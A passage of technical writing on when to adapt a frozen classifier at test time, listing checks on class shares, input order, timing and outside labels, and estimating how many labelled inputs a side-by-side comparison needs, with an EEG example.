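- **Class shares.** If about half of the inputs should belong to each class and the frozen model puts 85% in one, entropy minimisation is likely to make the imbalance worse. This check requires some idea of the true shares but no individual labels.
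- **Order of inputs.** When two equally common classes arrive in random order, consecutive inputs share a class about half the time. If the frozen model gives the same answer far more often than that, batch statistics are unsafe unless the system balances the batches first.
- **Mixed conditions.** The system should know when the surroundings, the device or the user changes, so that it can adapt to each condition separately.
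- **Time.** Adaptation under a deadline pays only if accuracy on the inputs served exceeds the frozen model's accuracy divided by the share served. A method that misses half of the inputs has to be more than twice as accurate as the frozen model.
- **Outside information.** A later correction by the user, a completed word or a selected target can provide better labels than the classifier's own confidence.

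If these checks are favourable, it makes sense to start with a correction that uses no pseudo-labels, such as updating the normalisation statistics or recentring the features. Pseudo-labels should then be used only if they improve on that simpler method, not just on the frozen model.

The last check is to run the adapted and frozen models side by side on labelled inputs, without acting on the adapted model's output. A large benefit takes few labelled inputs to detect. With two classes, if only the adapted model is right on 30% of inputs and only the frozen model is right on 5%, about 20 labelled inputs are enough to put the 25-point gain two standard errors above zero. If the shares are 10% and 5%, it takes about 240. An EEG user might accept 20 cued trials but not 240, so when the expected gain is small, it is more practical to leave the classifier frozen.
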